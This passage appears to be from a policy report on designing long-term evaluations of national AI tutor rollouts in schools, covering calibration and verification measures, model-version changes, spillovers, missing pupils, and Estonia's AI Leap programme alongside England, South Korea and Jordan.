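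Shaw and Nave asked for a single confidence rating for the whole test, which Trattner would not count as a probability. Trattner recommends asking about each answer and computing a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower Brier scores are better. A pupil who is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. But the score also depends on how much pupils know. A pupil who is always 90 percent sure and gets 90 percent of answers right averages 0.09, while one who is always 50 percent sure and gets half right averages 0.25, even though both pupils' confidence matches their accuracy. If pupils in schools that got the tutor early had merely learned less, their Brier scores would be worse, so researchers should also report accuracy and average confidence.

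Researchers can more easily observe whether pupils look for a second source. On a supervised computer with a few websites available, software can record what pupils search for, which pages they open and whether they compare them. Trattner warns that opening a page doesn't show that anyone understood it. More checking isn't always better either, since pupils who check everything wouldn't finish their homework. A useful measure is how much more often pupils check wrong answers than right ones.

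The last measure is the range of ideas across a whole class. If thirty pupils consult the same tutor about the causes of a war, each may write a better essay while the class ends up with fewer different explanations. Individual marks can't show this. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University in Italy, in which training in causal reasoning widened the range of ideas across the group. The training didn't raise marks on the grading scale, and researchers saw the wider range only when they analysed the texts by computer.

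Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, show how to measure whether AI makes essays more alike. They had an AI model rewrite each of 1,375 student essays in three ways, then scored the structure of every version on six features. Rewriting cut the variance in how tightly the essays' parts fitted together by 70 to 78 percent, but increased the variation in how many perspectives they included. No student took part in the rewriting, so the study provides no evidence about what years of AI use do to pupils. In the Middlebury experiment, where students did write with AI, Contractor and Reyes found that the essays were no more alike than those written without it.

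To learn about pupils' own thinking, a ministry would need to collect essays written without AI on a question with several defensible answers, because variety in answers to a question with one right answer mostly reflects mistakes. A class of thirty yields only one measure of variety, so a trial with a few schools would show very little. Variety is one of the few outcomes for which a national rollout has a clear advantage over anything smaller.

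### Testing verification skills a week later

Trattner combines several of these measures in a proposed protocol for testing what people retain after an AI has helped them check claims. It has five stages:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI and states how confident they are.
2. A lottery assigns people to one of four kinds of practice. Some see the AI's verdict first, while others see evidence and must commit to a judgement before the verdict appears. Others check claims without AI, and the rest do something unrelated for the same length of time.
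3. A second lottery decides when people in the two AI groups have the assistant for a set of new claims.
4. After one or two weeks, everyone judges more new claims without AI.
5. Researchers correct any false impressions.

The two groups without AI provide different comparisons. Suppose that at the delayed test people get 70 percent right after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising without it and 60 percent after no practice. AI practice is then better than no practice and as good as the practice it would replace. If people also do much better while they have the AI, Trattner calls this result "verification on loan".

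An early study by Trattner and collaborators shows how easily design details can weaken such a test. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to different kinds of practice. Those with AI judged four claims with it and then four without it, and their accuracy fell from 89 to 69 percent in one group and from 92 to 64 percent in the other. But they all used the assistant first, so tiredness may have contributed, and Trattner doesn't count these falls as a clean measure of the assistant's effect. About eight days later, 474 participants returned for a delayed test, which couldn't settle whether seeing the evidence first was better or worse than seeing the verdict first. The assistant was also always correct, so the study can't show whether people learned to catch its mistakes.

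Schools could use the protocol with few changes, since classes can easily practise in four different ways for a term. The third stage may itself teach pupils something, so Trattner suggests choosing at random who takes part. A test one or two weeks after practice can't replace comparing schools that got the tutors early with those that got them late after several years, but it could help explain the results of that comparison.

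### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI already offers the governments it works with a measurement system, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. OpenAI lists five components, and schools can add their own data.

| Component | What it does | Can researchers use it in schools without the product? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | No, and it isn't a measure |
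| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction | No |
| Learning quality graders | Score whether the learner reached the goal and whether the model taught well | No |
| Longitudinal learning graders | Track changes in a learner's engagement, persistence and study strategies | No |
| Standardised tests | Measure critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Yes, if pupils can take them outside ChatGPT |
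| Optional school data | Add exam scores, classroom observations and attendance | Yes |

The three components that analyse conversations require records of them. Late-school pupils may talk to chatbots at home, but the programme doesn't have those records. Researchers could therefore follow how early-school pupils change but couldn't tell whether pupils without the tutor were changing in the same way. Pupils who stop using the tutor would also drop out of the records, and they might be the ones it helped least.

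The suite also defines persistence differently from Liu and colleagues. OpenAI describes "task persistence" as how far a learner "sits with and pushes through" difficulties, and its graders look for this in conversations with the model. A pupil who keeps asking the tutor for hints might score well and still give up within a minute when working alone. Another who closes the tutor and solves the problem on paper might seem to have lost interest. It would be worth checking whether a pupil's persistence score predicts how often they skip problems in an unassisted test. If it doesn't, the suite would be much less useful for studying dependence.

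The standardised tests are the most promising component. Other organisations designed them, and they can serve their purpose without a chatbot. But OpenAI delivers them through ChatGPT, which is more familiar to pupils in schools that joined the rollout early, and this could distort comparisons with later schools. A ministry could avoid that problem by giving the same tests on paper or on another platform in every school.

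Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is suspicious of OpenAI for creating a new suite of measures after its own trial produced mixed results. This is reasonable because OpenAI also says it wants to use the suite to improve its models, and whoever chooses the measures affects which products look good. But OpenAI developed the suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford, which are also testing it in Estonia. According to Axios, OpenAI plans to release it publicly eventually, which would let outsiders check the graders. Until then, a government could use the suite to see how pupils work with the tutor, but it should use tests that OpenAI doesn't control to judge whether they can think without it.

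### Reasoning tests over several years

A pupil who learns percentages with a tutor should be able to use them elsewhere. Trattner sorts later tests by how far they are from the practice. In school, if pupils practised on a discounted jacket, a near test might ask about another one. An intermediate test might ask them to compare price changes on a graph. A far test might ask them to assess a politician's claim that crime is back where it started after rising by 20 percent and then falling by 20 percent, when it is actually 4 percent lower. Gains on the near test and none on the far test would suggest that pupils had learned only how to do one type of exercise.

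AI tutors are too new for anyone to know whether existing reasoning tests would detect their effects over several years. Raven's matrices, which researchers used in Peru and Romania, can detect slow changes, because average scores rose for decades in many countries in the twentieth century. Psychologists still argue about why they rose. But the test uses patterns of shapes, and a tutor that communicates mostly in text might change how well pupils build an argument without affecting their scores. A ministry would do better to combine Raven's matrices with tests of argument and evidence than to use them alone.

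Familiarity with the test is a bigger problem when the tutor can coach pupils for it. If officials announce which reasoning test they will use, schools that already have the tutor can use it to produce and explain hundreds of similar puzzles. Their pupils' scores would rise, perhaps by a lot, even if the pupils reasoned no better about anything else. Teachers in schools still waiting for the tutor can drill their pupils too, but with more effort. The ministry could reduce this distortion by keeping most questions secret, replacing them every year and giving different pupils different sets. It should also include some questions from subjects in which schools don't use the tutor.

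A study of atrophy has to test the same pupils more than once, but pupils also improve at a test by taking it repeatedly. If both groups of schools take the same tests, the effect of practice should largely cancel out when the groups are compared, unless pupils in one group learn more from it. Randomly choosing which pupils sit the intermediate tests would show how much practice matters, since the others would take only the first and final tests.

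Even with these precautions, a test may find no difference because it is too imprecise to detect one. Trattner recommends deciding in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, and claiming equivalence only if the whole plausible range falls within that limit. If a ministry would worry about a loss of 0.05 SD, a result of zero with a margin of 0.08 SD either way would not justify telling parents that the tutor is harmless.

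## Changing tutors, spillovers and other confounds

A good test can show that pupils in early schools reason worse than pupils in late schools, but it can't show why. After a few years the two groups may differ in more than how long they have used the tutor. The early schools may have started with an older version, for example, or trained their teachers better, or lost more of their weakest pupils before the test. Randomizing the order in which schools get the tutor removes only some of these confounds, and several of the rest grow as the study goes on.

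### An older model in the early schools

Developers change AI tutors often. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 experiments that Khan Academy ran on its tutor, Khanmigo, in five months. In one, Khan Academy replaced the OpenAI model behind the tutor, GPT-4o, with its successor, GPT-4.1, and the tutor then gave away final answers about 97 percent less often. For a study of dependence, pupils who used Khanmigo before that change were using quite a different product from those who used it afterwards.

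Estonia is planning a change in the opposite direction, to a more flexible app for 2026/27. Pupils complained that the school app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better, according to slides from AI Leap (TI-hüpe in Estonian). Pupils who started grade 10 this autumn may therefore get a tutor that gives answers sooner than the one last year's pupils began with.

Changing the tutor during a rollout can confuse the comparison between early and late schools. In a hypothetical country, a lottery decides which schools start in September 2026 and which start in September 2028. The tutor's first version lowers scores by 3 points for each year of use. In September 2028 the developer replaces it everywhere with a version that lowers them by only 1 point a year.

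In spring 2028, early pupils are 6 points behind, which is the effect of two years of the old version. By spring 2030, after four years of use, they have lost 8 points and late pupils have lost 2, so the gap is still 6. A child who used the new version for four years would lose 4. Researchers might add the two gaps to estimate the effect of long use, but that would give a loss of 12 points over four years, which is too high for either group of four-year users.

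If the new version were worse and pupils lost 5 points a year using it, the gap in 2030 would still be 6 and the sum would still be 12. But the early pupils would have lost 16 points, and pupils who used the new version for four years would lose 20. The 2030 gap doesn't measure the new version's effect, because both groups have used it for the same two years.

The 2028 gap still correctly measures what two years with the tutor did, including any updates during those years. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) defines effects this way, comparing a group's outcomes under its actual sequence of treatments with what they would have been if its treatment had not changed. A government can use the result to judge whether the programme was worthwhile. The 2030 gap also correctly measures the effect of having started two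 years earlier, with the old version. But two waves can't show what the new version does compared with no tutor, because every school already has a tutor when the new version arrives.

A more sophisticated statistical model won't solve this. An update that reaches every school on the same day makes the tutor's effect depend on the date, while a habit that builds up makes it depend on how long a school has had the tutor. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) show in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that a model built for one of these patterns can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the effect follows the other. They assume only one pattern is present. A tutor's effect probably follows both, so estimating a separate effect for each year of use, though otherwise good practice, is not safe on its own.

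Researchers can at least find out when the tutor changed by sending it the same messages every month and comparing the replies. Khan Academy keeps 63 such conversations, all from cases where Khanmigo gave the answer away. Tracking version names isn't enough, because companies don't always announce changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of identifying prime numbers, on which the results of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between March and June 2023. Monthly messages will still miss changes in how pupils behave. Udeshi and colleagues found that after each improvement to the tutor, some pupils soon discovered new ways to get the answer out of it, and part of the gain disappeared.

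### Keeping the old version in some schools

The simplest remedy is to leave some schools on the old version, but the provider of a commercial model may not allow it. When GPT-5 came out, schools and universities on ChatGPT Edu could keep the older models for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI still offers older models only for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The software around the model changes too. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that teachers can build by writing instructions (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, 2026). A school that had built its tutor as a custom GPT would have to move it to something else.

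Michaelov and colleagues point out that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, stays fixed as long as somebody keeps a copy. A ministry could build its tutor on such a model, or require a supplier to keep a named version running throughout the study. Either way, some pupils would be left with an ageing tutor for years, and they might well switch to a newer chatbot.

Randomising versions gives more information. Khan Academy already does this, but mostly by conversation, so the same pupil can have one version today and another tomorrow. That works for checking whether pupils get the next question right, but detecting a habit that takes a year to form requires keeping a whole school on one version.

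In the hypothetical country, a second lottery in 2028 could put half the schools in each wave on the old version until 2030 and the other half on the new one:

| Schools | 2026–28 | 2028–30 | Effect by spring 2030, compared with no tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, old version | Old | Old | −12 |
| Early, new version | Old | New | −8 |
| Late, old version | None | Old | −6 |
| Late, new version | None | New | −2 |

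Researchers can't observe the last column directly, because every school has a tutor in 2030, but they can observe the differences between rows. In both waves, schools on the new version score 4 points higher than schools on the old one. In the 2028 test, two years of the old version had lowered scores by 6 points, so two years of the new version lower them by about 2, provided the old version was as harmful in 2028–30 as before. Researchers can also measure the effect of two further years with an unchanged tutor from the 6-point gap between early and late schools on the old version. These estimates are less precise because each comparison now uses half as many schools.

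### Training that comes with the tutor

Schools rarely get a tutor by itself. In Estonia, teachers got accounts and training months before their pupils had the app, and by the spring two thirds of the schools had active groups in which teachers learned from each other. In the Czech and Slovak trial, the curiosity tool came with a teachers' manual, training and monitoring. In such cases, a comparison of early and late schools measures the combined effect of the tutor and the support around it.

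Extra help of this kind can hide a harmful tutor, as the earlier example with teacher training showed. In the first year, though, launch problems may have the opposite effect. Indiana paid for AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24, and pupils used it less than the schools had asked for, partly because the launch was quick and the suppliers provided training late, according to K-12 Dive. Schools that join later may avoid such problems, in which case the early schools' first-year results would understate what the tutor can do.

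Introducing the parts of a programme at different times can help separate their effects. Estonian teachers were trained before their pupils had the app. If some schools had not yet joined the programme at that point, comparing them with the schools that had would have shown what the training did alone. A better design would give every school the training and devices at the start and use the lottery only to decide which schools get the tutor first. That costs more initially, and trained teachers in the waiting schools may start using general chatbots in class. If it is too expensive, a ministry could give a random group of schools the training without the tutor.

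Teachers also use the same package differently. In the Medly trial, Harrison and colleagues heard back from teachers in only six of the 39 classroom trials. Two had set the activities as homework and four had used them in lessons. Over several years, schools that get the tutor early will probably settle into routines that later schools haven't yet developed, so it would be useful to record how each school uses the tutor, as well as how much.

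### Spillovers between schools

Spillovers occur when one school's tutor affects pupils at another, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* explains for experiments in general. A girl at an early school might lend her login to a cousin at a late one, or a teacher might email the tutor's worksheets to a friend there. Some of the tutor's effect, whether harm or benefit, then reaches the late schools too, so the gap between the groups understates it.

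Competition has the opposite effect. If the tutor helped early pupils win 100 university places that late pupils would otherwise have won, the early schools would end up 200 places ahead, although the total number of university students would be unchanged. Competition matters little for a reasoning test but a great deal for studies that follow pupils into university and work.

Researchers can look for shared access by asking pupils which AI tools they use. Bartos and colleagues planned to do this in both groups, with the trial's own tool listed as an option. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low looked for effects on pupils in grades that did not have Khanmigo and found none, but their test could have missed small effects.

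A two-stage lottery can measure spillovers properly. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, describe designs that first draw lots for the share of each group that gets a treatment, and then draw lots for who gets it. In an invented example with 30 districts, the first lottery gives the tutor to no schools in ten districts, to half the schools in another ten and to every school in the rest. The second lottery picks the schools in the half-covered districts. Average scores two years later might look like this:

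| Share of the district's schools with the tutor | Schools with the tutor | Schools without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 |
| Half | 494 | 498 |
| All | 492 | – |

A study of only the half-covered districts would find that pupils with the tutor lost 4 points relative to pupils without it. Compared with pupils in districts that had no tutors, however, those with the tutor had lost 6 points and those without it had lost 2. Where every school had the tutor, the loss was 8 points, which is the relevant figure for a national programme.

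Economists have used such designs to measure, for example, whether helping some job-seekers takes jobs from others, and the textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* lists several. These designs need large samples. Baird and colleagues show that the better a design measures spillovers, the worse it detects the average effect. A ministry whose sample is too small to measure both could draw lots for whole districts, so that most of a late school's neighbours are also waiting.

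### New rules, new exams and new marking

Governments will change other policies during the study. Los Angeles and New York City moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms in September 2026, according to Accelerate, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school pupils. If early and late schools are under the same rules and react in the same way, the effect cancels out. Where districts set their own rules, a lottery balances the differences on average, but it could easily leave them unbalanced if there are only a few districts.

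The same rule can also affect the two groups differently. Suppose a country bans phones in every school. Pupils in late schools lose ChatGPT during lessons, while pupils in early schools still have the tutor on school laptops. The ban changes the comparison from mostly tutor versus chatbots to something closer to tutor versus no AI. A tutor that is better than a chatbot but worse than no AI could therefore look helpful before the ban and harmful after it, even if the tutor stayed the same.

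Something similar may already be happening outside schools. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began moving users it believes to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT built for learning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If that version is better for learning than the one it replaces, pupils in waiting schools will do better and every official tutor will look worse. A ministry can't prevent this, but it can keep a dated list of such changes, check whether the gap between early and late schools shifts suddenly soon after them, and report results for each period separately.

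Teachers are also changing their practices. In the Estonian programme's surveys, the share who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66 percent in late 2025 to 71 percent in spring 2026. Over the same period, the share rose from 43 to 48 percent for feedback and from 29 to 31 percent for marking. Most of these changes came before pupils had general access to the app, so teachers in schools that join other countries' rollouts late would probably change their practices too.

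Changes in marking can make school grades useless for comparing the groups. If teachers in early schools started giving less credit for polished essays written at home, grades there would fall even if pupils reasoned as well as ever. The Medly test had a milder version of this problem. An AI marked the answers and class teachers checked the marks and could change them, so a teacher who knew which pupils had used Medly could have marked them a little more generously. The remedy is to give everyone the same test and have it marked by people who don't know which school each paper came from. A new computer-based exam could also favour pupils in early schools, who may be more used to working on computers, so it would be worth giving some pupils in both groups a paper version.

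But researchers shouldn't adjust for everything that differs. If teachers stop setting essays because every pupil has a tutor, and pupils then write worse, the missing essays are one way the tutor did harm. Comparing only schools that set the same number of essays would hide that effect.

### Pupils who leave or miss the test

Every long study loses pupils who move away, drop out of school or miss the test. Losing similar pupils from early and late schools makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The comparison is biased if the tutor affects who stays, and the bias can go either way. For example, a tutor that helped struggling pupils stay in school would make early schools look worse, because those pupils would take the test there but not at late schools.

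In Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee study, pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, so if Khanmigo worked, the pupils it helped most would have left first. The researchers therefore kept every pupil in the study, including those who had left the sessions. Among the pupils still attending, those in the Khanmigo grades had started about 0.09 SD behind the others. Among all the pupils, the difference was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

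In many studies, researchers can't get the missing results, but they can work out how much the missing pupils might matter. The Medly trial lost 27.7 percent of the pupils offered the tutor and 33.2 percent of the others, so about 72 of every 100 pupils offered Medly took the final test, compared with 67 of every 100 in the other group. The extra five or six are pupils who would have been missing without Medly. Nobody knows which ones they are, so researchers calculate the effect twice. Leaving out the highest-scoring 7.6 percent of the Medly pupils who took the test, about 25 pupils, gives the lowest plausible effect. Leaving out the lowest-scoring 7.6 percent gives the highest.

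These limits are called Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. If scores follow a bell curve, each limit is about 0.15 SD from the original estimate, so the trial's gain of 0.33 SD could be as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.48, before allowing for sampling error. The method assumes the tutor never makes a pupil less likely to take the test, which may be false if the tutor bores some pupils. The limits apply only to pupils who would have taken the test whichever group they were in.

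Medly's gain was large enough to remain clear after this calculation, but a small long-term effect might not be. Even if 80 percent of early pupils and 78 percent of late pupils took the test, the limits would be about 0.06 SD on either side of the estimate, which is more than the 0.05 SD loss that a ministry might worry about.

Preventing dropout is therefore better than putting bounds on its effects. Bartos and colleagues drew lots only after schools had signed up, parents had agreed and pupils had taken the first tests, so the lottery couldn't affect who refused at those stages. They also pay the teachers who take part, partly to keep them in the trial. Unlike most researchers, a ministry can follow pupils to their next school and test them there. It could also pick a random sample of the pupils who missed the test and make a serious effort to reach them, since 200 results from such a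 sample are more useful than 2,000 from pupils who were easy to find.

Pupils who change schools should count as members of the school they attended when the lottery took place. Otherwise the groups might no longer be random, because parents could move their children to get or avoid the tutor. Even so, pupils who move make the difference between the groups harder to measure. In Tennessee, where the lottery chose grades, a quarter of the comparison pupils in the second year had used Khanmigo in the first. A whole cohort could likewise use the tutor before joining the comparison group if primary schools got it in 2026 and the secondary schools they feed got it in 2028. To prevent this, a ministry should draw lots for primary and secondary schools together, area by area.

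### What a lottery removes and what it leaves

| Confound | Does a lottery among schools remove it? | What happens over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Keen or well-equipped schools go first | Yes, on average | Without a lottery, the bias grows if those schools are also improving faster |
| Local rules unrelated to the tutor | Yes, on average, if there are many districts | Depends on how often the rules change |
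| New versions of the tutor | No, unless lots also decide the version | Grows with each update |
| Training and devices that arrive with the tutor | No, unless the waiting schools get them too | Usually shrinks as the late schools catch up |
| Spillovers | No, but a two-stage lottery measures them | Probably grows as more schools join |
| National changes that affect one group more | No | Grows |
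| Missing pupils | Only those who leave before the lottery | Grows |

New versions of the tutor are probably the most serious of these confounds over five years or more. Developers will replace the model many times in that period, and once every school in the rollout has the tutor, a lottery among schools can't show how the latest version compares with no tutor. Missing pupils are the next most serious, because the effects are small and a long study may fail to link more than half of its participants to their records, as happened in Peru and the Gambia. But a ministry can do much more about missing pupils than about new versions, because it already keeps the school records, while OpenAI or Google decides when to retire a model.

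## Whether governments will randomise and share the data

Only a government can randomise the order in which a whole country's schools get a tutor, and only a government can keep pupils' records long enough for researchers to follow them into adulthood. Estonia looked well placed to do both because it is small and keeps good digital records, and university researchers began planning an evaluation the month it announced its programme, AI Leap. But Estonia gave the tutor to nearly every upper secondary school at once.

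### Estonia's first year

The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced the initiative in February 2025 in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), with a launch date of 1 September. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) put the first wave at about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers.

Teachers had accounts from August 2025, but pupils had to wait until late January 2026. According to Apolitical, Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons, and the rules on children's data were an obstacle until parliament amended the law in December. Committee minutes from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, show that the law makes each school responsible for its pupils' data, because the school decides what the data are used for. So most pupils could use the app for only about the last four months of the programme's first school year.

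The app, called Iti, is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted for schools. When a pupil requests an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. The developers adjust the app when it doesn't meet these criteria. It keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. If a pupil's messages contain warning signs, it is meant to direct the pupil to Estonian support services.

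The programme measured take-up against its own targets:

| Pupils' app | March 2026 | May 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened | 7,700 | 12,417 (62% of pupils invited) | 80% |
| Active users | Just under half of account holders each week | 5,705 in the month (46% of account holders) | 60% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | – | 3.07 (spring survey of 182 pupils) | 4.2 |

The May figure for active users overstates take-up because it leaves out the pupils who never opened an account. Of the 19,674 pupils invited, 29 percent were monthly users. At that level of take-up, a margin of error of 0.03 SD on the effect of being offered the tutor becomes about 0.10 SD on the effect for monthly users.

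According to TI-hüpe, 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools had joined the programme, but only 130 had signed the contract for the pupils' ChatGPT app. The other 24 or so are probably not a good comparison group. TI-hüpe counts the invited pupils as 100 percent of those eligible, so the missing schools are probably very small, or their pupils use the programme's Gemini app instead.

Schools that had the app also used it very differently. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme describes interviewing 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April. The participant was most surprised by how much the schools differed, as people at some of them didn't know how to create an account. Some of this variation was probably inevitable, because principals are responsible for running the programme at their schools, according to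 Euronews.

In 2026/27 the programme is taking in new tenth-graders and vocational schools, a total of 38,000 pupils. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), vocational schools started a year later because AI Leap's organisers were cautious about how much they could handle, and because the schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with many more general subjects.

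Estonia has staged its rollout by type of school, with vocational schools joining a year after other upper secondary schools. Vocational pupils differ from other upper secondary pupils in their courses, earlier results and plans, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the tutor's effects. The groups are also not fully separate, because on 1 September 2026 the vocational centre in Pärnu merged with an adult upper secondary school that had already been in the programme for a year.

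Basic schools, which teach grades 1 to 9, are more promising. Up to 15,000 of their teachers are due to get AI tools and training this year, but their pupils still can't use Iti. If Estonia decides to extend the app to them, it could still draw lots to decide which schools get it first, and their teachers would already have been trained. But Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, says these pupils already use AI on a massive scale, so those waiting for Iti wouldn't be growing up without AI.

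### What Estonia randomised

Jaan Aru, the University of Tartu scientist who leads the impact study, told a commission of the Estonian Academy of Sciences in October 2025 that the ideal study would randomly assign schools to a group with the programme or a group without it. He said political and ethical reasons made this impossible (minutes by Lehis and Vilo, 2025, *Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia tehisaru ja aju komisjoni koosoleku protokoll nr 3/2025*).

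Aru proposed two substitutes. One was to test pupils during the school year and see how their results changed. The other was to use machine learning to look for changes in pupils' conversations with the app, for example in how motivated they were or how well they reflected on their own learning.

Neither tests at the start and end of the study nor analysis of pupils' conversations with the app can make up for the missing comparison schools. The education ministry acknowledges in its data-protection application for the study that the tests can't isolate the app's effect. Pupils who don't use the app have no conversations to analyse.

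A later Apolitical article makes the study sound more rigorous, calling it "a large-scale randomised controlled trial" of how, and under what conditions, the app affects learning. It does not explain what the trial randomised, and it also says that Estonia covered the whole country from day one so that every student had the same access. A note on the article says that AI helped to write it, so "randomised" may be a mistake. TI-hüpe's slides from August 2026 list a research study with more than 9,000 pupils but don't mention random assignment.

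The two accounts could both be right if the researchers randomised within schools. For example, they might have randomised when classes were encouraged to use the app, or which version each pupil received. Such a trial could show whether encouragement raises scores or whether one version teaches better than another, but not how pupils would have developed over several years without an official tutor. We can conclude from the public record only that Estonia did not randomise schools, and that nobody has said publicly what, if anything, it did randomise.

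No results are out yet. Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026, while TI-hüpe plans to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and impact results in 2027/28. TI-hüpe describes the impact results as the first scientific evidence on AI and learning from a whole population. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) mentions no measured effects on learning. It reports that Aru said at a meeting in Tallinn in November that pupils may not prefer the kind of app that best supports learning.

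### Is it fair to make some schools wait?

Estonia has a strong case against a lottery. AI Leap's premise is that pupils were already using chatbots to get quick answers, and that this would widen the gap between those with strong learning skills and those without. If this is right, pupils at schools waiting for Iti would be left with a worse way of using AI, and a ministry that believed this but still held a lottery would knowingly leave half its pupils without help.

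The ministry didn't know whether Iti would help or harm learners. Short trials had found both losses and gains, and the Turkish tutor with guardrails, perhaps the closest to Iti, had produced neither. Medical researchers face the same problem when they give some patients a new drug and others the old one. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this is ethical when experts genuinely disagree about which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a hunch. Experts plainly disagree about whether AI tutors help learners.

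The argument that a lottery is a fair way to share something scarce works well for El Salvador but less well for Estonia. AI Leap's first year had a budget of 4 million euros for about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers, or about 160 euros per person. Estonia could evidently afford to include everyone, and accounts are cheap to add once a contract exists. Training was probably scarcer, since the organisers were cautious about taking on vocational schools.

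Many Estonian pupils had to wait anyway. Vocational pupils waited a year, basic-school pupils are still waiting, and those who were in grade 12 in 2025/26 left without the app. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that vocational school heads had been almost cross with him, in a good way, because the programme hadn't reached them yet. So the country accepted unequal access without getting the comparison a lottery would have provided. It could, for instance, have started with a random half of the upper secondary schools and a random half of the vocational schools. With the same total number of places, no more pupils would have had to wait.

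A lottery does create a political problem that a rollout order chosen by officials avoids. Officials can tell a vocational school that it has to wait because its courses are changing, and most people will accept that. Telling a school that it lost a draw is harder, especially if the school next door won. A lottery can also sound like an experiment on children, although introducing an untested tutor everywhere is also an experiment on them, without a comparison group.

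The ethical argument for making some schools wait weakens as evidence comes in. If pupils at early schools were clearly learning more after two years, a ministry would find it very hard to justify keeping the tutor from the rest for another three. If early pupils were doing badly, it would have to change or withdraw the tutor. Either decision would end the comparison. But short-term gains don't settle what happens after five years, and a ministry could decide in advance how large the results must be to end the wait. Parents also need to know that their child's school is part of a study, and to have a say in whether researchers test the child and keep the results.

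The objections mostly disappear if every school has a tutor and the lottery decides only which version. Estonia has an opportunity to do this because pupils find Iti's constant questions annoying and Visak wants research to guide changes to the app. Giving a more flexible version to a random half of schools for a year would deprive nobody of access. It would show whether the flexible version makes pupils worse at working alone, though not whether they would be better off without a tutor.

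### England, South Korea and Jordan

England plans to make AI tutoring tools available to up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027, with trials in schools before then. This order is better than Estonia's because some evidence should arrive before the tools reach most of the pupils. But the trials would have to be quick. Even a school that began in September 2026 would have the tools only about fifteen months before they became available nationally. That head start would help researchers study long-term effects only if some schools still went without the tools after that.

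England does have a good institution for such trials, the Education Endowment Foundation, which the government set up in 2011 to fund trials of teaching methods. The foundation hires evaluators independent of the people who run the programmes and publishes results whether or not they are flattering. Schools in its trials often agree to wait for a programme, sometimes in return for a payment. English schools have therefore accepted roughly the arrangement that Estonia considered impossible, though for one programme at a time and usually for a year or two.

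Governments can also reverse a rollout, as South Korea did. In March 2025 it introduced AI digital textbooks for English, mathematics and computing in several grades. These mostly adjusted exercises to each pupil, so they were closer to Khan Academy's practice software than to a tutor that holds a conversation. The education ministry had wanted to make them compulsory, but after objections from parents, teachers and opposition politicians it let schools choose for the first year. About a third of schools adopted them, with nearly all doing so in Daegu and fewer than one in ten in Sejong. In August 2025, two months after a change of president, the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to optional supplementary materials. Many schools then stopped using them.

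Researchers can't learn much by comparing Daegu with Sejong, since local education politics influenced which schools signed up. The schools that dropped the textbooks are more interesting because their pupils had an AI tool for a few months and then lost it, which is when dependence should appear. But that is a short time, and these schools had probably used the textbooks least.

A lottery among volunteer schools in 2025 would have given a fair comparison for that first term, but an election could still have disrupted it. A study that needs a five-year wait will outlast most ministers, so it probably needs support from more than one party or a contract that is expensive to break.

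Jordan has reported more users than any of these programmes, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation of what students learned with its assistant, Siraj. Every school may already have access, in which case even a good study begun now would have to compare age groups, or heavy users with light users. Publishing each school's start date would still help and would cost almost nothing.

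### Records that expire in 2030

Under the ministry's data-protection application, the researchers are to anonymise the Estonian study's records by the end of 2030. This removes whatever links a record to a person, so nobody can add new information about that pupil afterwards. A pupil who was 16 when Iti arrived will be about 21 by then, so researchers might learn whether they went to university, but not how they reasoned or what they earned at 30. Earnings were the outcome that made Kenya's deworming trial famous.

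Estonia could choose a later date under European data protection law, which allows researchers to keep personal data longer for scientific purposes if they protect it properly. One common method is to store test results under a code and leave the list that matches codes to names with a separate body, such as a national statistics office. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation keeps data from its trials in an archive that researchers can link to later school records.

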